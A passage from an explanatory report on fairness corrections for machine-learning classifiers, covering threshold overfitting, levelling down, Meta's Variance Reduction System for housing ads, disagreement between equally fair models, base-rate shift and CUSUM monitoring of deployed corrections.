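The remaining failure was with the random forest that predicts maths results. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records that trained the forest, and a random forest nearly memorises its training data. On those records almost every score is close to 0 or 1 and matches the true outcome, so thresholds anywhere in the middle give the same decisions. New people get scores in the middle, where the exact thresholds matter. Narla repeated the procedure, this time withholding a quarter of the training data from the forest and setting the thresholds on that quarter.

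| Failed case | Original result | Result after the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Small groups dropped |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Small groups dropped |
| ACS income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Small groups dropped |
| ACS income, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Small groups dropped |
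| Maths results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Held-out thresholds |
| Medical care, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 | Held-out thresholds |

The maths result is uncertain because the dataset has only 395 students. A test set of a fifth would hold about 80, and a gap measured on 80 people can easily be off by 20 points. For logistic regression and boosted trees, thresholds set on held-out data narrowed the gap less in all four comparisons, probably because they were based on fewer people.

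Both lessons apply to learned corrections. An adversary can't learn anything reliable from seven people, and they will hardly change a penalty averaged over the training data. Overfitting may be worse than with thresholds, because a learned correction has many more parameters. If the frozen model has memorised its training data, a correction trained on the same records is fitted only to confident, correct scores, and the scores in use will be quite different. The experiments on RBMD and COMMOD would not reveal this problem, since their frozen model was a logistic regression, which memorises little. Anyone correcting a random forest or a large network should keep separate data for training the correction.

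Retraining for fairness has the same two problems. A gap measured on seven people is still meaningless, and in experiments by Ţifrea and colleagues, a network retrained with a fairness penalty memorised the few dozen people whose group was labelled. Dropping small groups from the measurement stops a handful of decisions from determining the result for everyone else, but it doesn't protect the members of those groups.

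### Should near-fair models be left alone?

The evidence that thresholds harm near-fair models is weaker than "3 of 4" suggests. One of the three increases was only a tenth of a point. The other two come from the farm loans, where the thresholds also raised the share of businesses flagged as likely defaulters. With boosted trees, that share rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. When a model flags only about 2% of every group, the gap between groups has to be small, even if their rates differ greatly in relative terms.

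A small gap can be misleading. On data from Lending Club, a marketplace for personal loans, the boosted trees had a gap of only 2.4 points, but they flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as the richest. The poorest quarter actually defaulted only 1.44 times as often.

Correcting a model that is already nearly fair may be risky, because a measured gap close to zero is mostly noise. *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020) applied seven fairness methods to 40 models. On the five least biased models, all three post-processing methods increased bias, while adversarial retraining and two methods that change the training data worked. Retraining may therefore avoid this failure, although four of the five models appear to use the small German Credit dataset.

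Learned corrections may also be safer here than group thresholds. ThresholdOptimizer sets every cut-off from scratch, whereas RBMD and FRAPPÉ penalise departures from the frozen model, so they should change its outputs only slightly when there is little disparity to remove. Neither study tested RBMD or FRAPPÉ.

### Parity that leaves everyone worse off

At Lending Club, the thresholds reduced the ratio between the poorest and richest quarters from 2.78 to 0.97, almost exact parity, by flagging far more people. The predicted default rate rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. If the lender refuses everyone the model flags, both poor and rich borrowers are much worse off. Reaching parity by making outcomes worse for one group without making them better for another is called levelling down.

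The fairness constraint may not be the main cause, because the study also changed the decision objective. The original models flagged anyone with at least a 50% chance of default, whereas Narla had ThresholdOptimizer maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If a share π of borrowers default, flagging someone whose chance of default is η raises the true positive rate in proportion to η/π and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to (1 − η)/(1 − π). Flagging therefore raises balanced accuracy whenever η exceeds π. At Lending Club, where π is 20%, this lowers the best cut-off from 50% to 20%. A single cut-off of 20% for everybody would also have flagged many more borrowers.

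Narla acknowledges this and says separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which the study lacks. Tuning for balanced accuracy also inflates the accuracy losses. On Law School, where about nine in ten students pass, it raises the best cut-off for predicting a pass from a probability of 50% to about 90%. Boosted trees lost 15.9 points of accuracy there, and much of that loss may have nothing to do with fairness.

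The bank from the first section is a clearer example. To satisfy equalized odds, it refused ten randomly chosen people in group B and accepted nobody new in group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the way researchers define fairness normally leads to corrections that harm one group without helping another. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains once the false alarms reach an unacceptable level, the only way to close it is to miss more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody.

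Levelling down happens because parity requires the groups' rates to be equal but does not fix their level, and developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the decisions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, as the optimal thresholds for demographic parity do.

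Retraining doesn't prevent this. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard Fairlearn retraining example on the Adult dataset with three fairness criteria, and each time the better-off group's rate fell while the other's rose. Reweighting the training data had the same effect on the German Credit dataset. They also cite a 2022 study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. Fairness reports often omit such losses because they give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

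Not every loss to the better-off group is levelling down in the strict sense. If the bank has money for only 80 loans, each additional loan in group A means one fewer in group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that are unavoidable because resources are limited from those that a fairness method causes by changing the total number of favourable decisions. The Adult result above, where one group gained and the other lost, is also easier to defend than a change that benefits nobody.

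### Minimum rates instead of equal ones

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which replaces equality with a minimum that every group must reach. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) expresses this as M(a) > t for every group a, where M can be the acceptance rate, the true positive rate or another measure. The user still has to choose both the measure M and the minimum t.

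For example, the bank could require a true positive rate of at least 0.70 in each group. Group B already has 0.75, so its cut-off can stay the same. The bank lowers group A's cut-off until it accepts 28 of the 40 good payers instead of 24. This also lets in some more defaulters. The groups' true positive rates still differ by five points, but no good payer loses a loan.

*OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, can set minimum rates for each group by moving group thresholds. One example requires a true positive rate of at least 0.7 for every group in a collection of skin photographs. The toolkit can also combine demographic parity with an option that forces levelling up.

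If all groups share one minimum, the better-off group can still fall to it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this by combining equality with a separate minimum for each group. If each minimum is set at the group's current position, no group can end up worse off than it started. Minimax fairness, an older idea, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. *Resource-constrained Fairness* points out that minimax fairness counts only prediction errors as harm, whereas a minimum can apply directly to loans granted or cancers found.

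Levelling up usually means more favourable decisions in total, so a bank with a fixed budget can't always meet a minimum rate for every group. Learned corrections would also need a different training objective, because an adversary does equally badly whether training raises group A's scores or lowers group B's, which leaves the accuracy term to decide which happens. A penalty on any group's shortfall from the minimum rate could replace the adversary, but the experiments on RBMD, COMMOD and FRAPPÉ did not try this.

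### Levelling down in Meta's housing advertisements

Meta uses a learned adjustment, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), on a very large scale. Meta built it under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused the company of discriminatory housing advertising. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

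When someone opens Facebook, the advertisements that could appear compete in an auction on their total value:

total value = bid × predicted chance of a click or similar action + ad quality.

A housing ad with a bid of 10, a predicted chance of 2% and a quality of 0.05 has a value of 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.35, the same as if it had multiplied the prediction by 1.5. Unlike in RBMD, a positive multiplier can change the outcome, because ads compete with one another and don't have to cross a fixed cut-off. Meta (2023) also describes the adjustment as applied after the models make their predictions, but neither account says whether the company also changed the prediction models.

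A small controller chooses when to raise the bid. It receives a learned summary of the user and the direction of the ad's current imbalance, but not the user's gender or race. The imbalance, which Meta calls variance, is the share of showings that would have to move between groups to match the makeup of the eligible audience. If that audience is half men and half women and the ad has gone 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Meta uses race estimates based on surnames and zip codes.

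According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), a third-party reviewer confirmed in December 2023 that VRS met the settlement's standards. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta by buying 36 pairs of identical ads (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on, and gave every ad a $20 budget.

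Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. This result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible audience's true make-up and estimated it from the average audience of the VRS ads. With VRS, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. Neither figure depends on that estimate. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad that normally goes mostly to Black women, both groups compared saw less of the ad with VRS, which is levelling down. However, all six tests used this one ad.

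The settlement's terms allow this. They measure balance by showings, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex. They also let Meta miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of larger housing ads. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% could account for 79% of all showings, though they do not establish that Meta exempts large ads.

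The loss of reach was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the same $20 into four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ads generally reached more people in every group than they did with VRS. Retraining the prediction models would not by itself prevent levelling down, because a retrained system could also balance an audience by showing the ad to fewer people. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that ads not be shown fewer times.

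### Equally fair models that affect different people

Two corrected models can have the same accuracy and the same disparity but reverse decisions about different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained a neural network on each of five datasets and applied to it several fairness methods tuned to give similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them.

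That measure exaggerates the disagreement when methods change different numbers of decisions. On a credit dataset where the overlap was below 2%, one method changed 0.42% of decisions and another changed 18.4%. Even if the second method had changed every decision that the first did, the overlap could not have exceeded 2.3%. Comparing repeated runs is more informative. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times and counted the people whose decision changed every time.

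| Method for demographic parity | Adult: changed on average | Adult: changed in all ten runs | COMPAS: changed on average | COMPAS: changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial retraining | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Exponentiated gradient (retraining) | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| Learned fair representations (changed data) | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
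| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

Retraining therefore usually makes this problem worse. With adversarial retraining on COMPAS, whether a particular defendant's decision changed depended mostly on the training run. Fairness training does not cause all of this variation, since two networks trained only for accuracy also disagree about some people. The two post-processing methods were much more stable, and Krco and colleagues conclude that post-processing changes the fewest decisions on all five datasets. But in their own figures for Dutch census data, reject-option classification, a post-processing method, changed 48% of decisions, more than any other method.

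Equally fair models can also differ in how many people they accept. On Adult, learned fair representations gave about 17% of people the favourable prediction, while reject-option classification gave it to about 9%, mainly by lowering the men's rate. With exponentiated gradient on Adult, more than 37% of the changes to predictions worked against parity by favouring a man or going against a woman.

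Long and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Krco and colleagues cite, proved that fairness constraints can make this kind of disagreement between models worse. The disagreement isn't always unjust, since either choice is defensible when two applicants are equally likely to repay and the bank can accept only one. Hardt and colleagues make such choices openly by randomising thresholds. The objection is stronger when the owner picks one of several equally good models without knowing there was a choice, and so can't tell a refused applicant why the change affected them. Comparing acceptance rates and affected groups across several candidate models would at least make the choice deliberate.

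Narla found that two identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, which uses randomised thresholds, gave different decisions because the program draws random numbers when it makes predictions as well as when it sets thresholds. Without a fixed seed, an applicant near the cut-off could get a different decision by applying again.

Krco and colleagues did not test learned rescaling. RBMD and COMMOD limit how many decisions change, but not which ones. They also train against an adversary from random starting weights, so their results may vary more between runs than those of thresholds.

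### When repayment rates change

A correction that worked when the bank installed it can stop working when conditions change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies one common kind of change, in which the share of people who repay, called the base rate, changes by different amounts in different groups. Within each group, people who repay still look the same in the data as they did before, and so do people who default.

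Under that assumption, a fixed classifier keeps its true and false positive rates in every group. Equalized odds and equal opportunity therefore survive. Demographic parity does not, because a group's acceptance rate depends on its base rate π:

acceptance rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

Suppose the bank accepts 80% of group A's good payers and 20% of its defaulters. If the base rate of good payers is 0.30, the bank accepts 0.24 + 0.14, or 38% of the group. If the base rate falls to 0.20, it accepts 0.16 + 0.16, or 32%. If group B's acceptance rate stays at 38%, a gap of six percentage points opens without any change to the model.

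Parity holds after the change only if both groups' acceptance rates move equally. Each rate moves by the change in the group's base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.6 in group A, so a 10-point fall in its base rate lowers its acceptance rate by 6 points. If the difference is 0.5 in group B, its acceptance rate would fall equally only if its base rate happened to fall by exactly 12 points, which would be a coincidence.

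The scores also become wrong, and Bayes' rule gives the repair. For a person with features x in group a, the logit of the true probability is

log[P(x | repays, a) / P(x | defaults, a)] + log[π/(1 − π)].

The first term compares how common these features are among good payers and defaulters, which by assumption has not changed. Only the second term changes, so

new logit = old logit + log[π_new/(1 − π_new)] − log[π_old/(1 − π_old)].

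For a base rate falling from 0.30 to 0.20, the shift is log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.30/0.70) = −1.386 + 0.847, or about −0.54. Everyone in the group gets the same shift, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.70, 0.60 becomes 0.47, and 0.50 becomes 0.37. Keeping the old scores and raising the group's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.63 would give the same decisions.

This correction adds one constant per group, which a rescaling factor can't easily reproduce. It makes the scores accurate again but doesn't make the decisions equal across groups. Here it would lower group A's acceptance rate further, so the bank would have to reset its group thresholds afterwards to restore parity.

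The bank can estimate the new base rate before it learns who repays. It watches the acceptance rate and solves the earlier formula for π:

π = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

An acceptance rate of 32% gives (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. In simulations, Asiaee and Aryan needed data on about 500 recent people per group to bring the parity gap below five points.

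In the main simulation, the uncorrected model had a gap of 10.6 points after the change. New thresholds on the shifted scores cut it to 2.0 points, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. New thresholds on the old scores did almost as well, with a gap of 2.3 points at the same accuracy, as expected, because a constant shift doesn't change the order of people within a group. The shift mainly helps the bank choose how many people to accept. Both versions widened the equalized-odds gap from 3 points to about 15.

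Asiaee and Aryan also ran tests on the Adult dataset, but they created the change by resampling the data so that their assumption held. A recession could break that assumption by changing the characteristics of a typical defaulter. The error rates could then change, and equalized odds would no longer be guaranteed. The method also requires each person's group as an input, so a group-blind correction can't apply the shift directly.

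Retraining for fairness in advance would not help, because the result holds for any fixed classifier. Retraining again on recent data would help, but the bank may have to wait years to learn who repaid. A bank that can update a correction from recent applications alone avoids this wait.

### Watching a correction after deployment

Narla tested a monitor called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which helps an owner notice a change by adding up small excesses over time. At each check, it adds the amount by which the parity gap exceeds 11 points, which is the limit of 10 plus an allowance of 1. It raises an alert when the total passes 10 points. A gap that stays at 13 points adds 2 each time and triggers an alert at the sixth check, although a single reading of 13 might look like noise.

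Narla simulated a change that moved each corrected model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor caught five of the 21 models seven or eight checks after the change began. It flagged nine others within two checks of deployment, because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. The other seven never triggered an alert. Narla set the size of the change, so these counts show how the monitor performed, not how often real corrections fail.

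Three of the nine early alerts would probably disappear with better measurement. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people left the boosted trees for ACS income with a gap of 7.8 points, and choosing thresholds on held-out data left two of the random forests with gaps of 3.7 and 0.7 points. A monitor therefore needs a minimum group size as much as the original audit does.

Models retrained for fairness need the same monitoring. The owner can check demographic parity quickly because it requires only decisions and groups. Checking equalized odds also requires waiting for the true outcomes. Even the owner of a group-blind correction needs a sample of recorded groups to check it. An EU bank that deletes its group labels after training, as Article 4a may require, could keep using the correction without being able to tell that it had stopped working.
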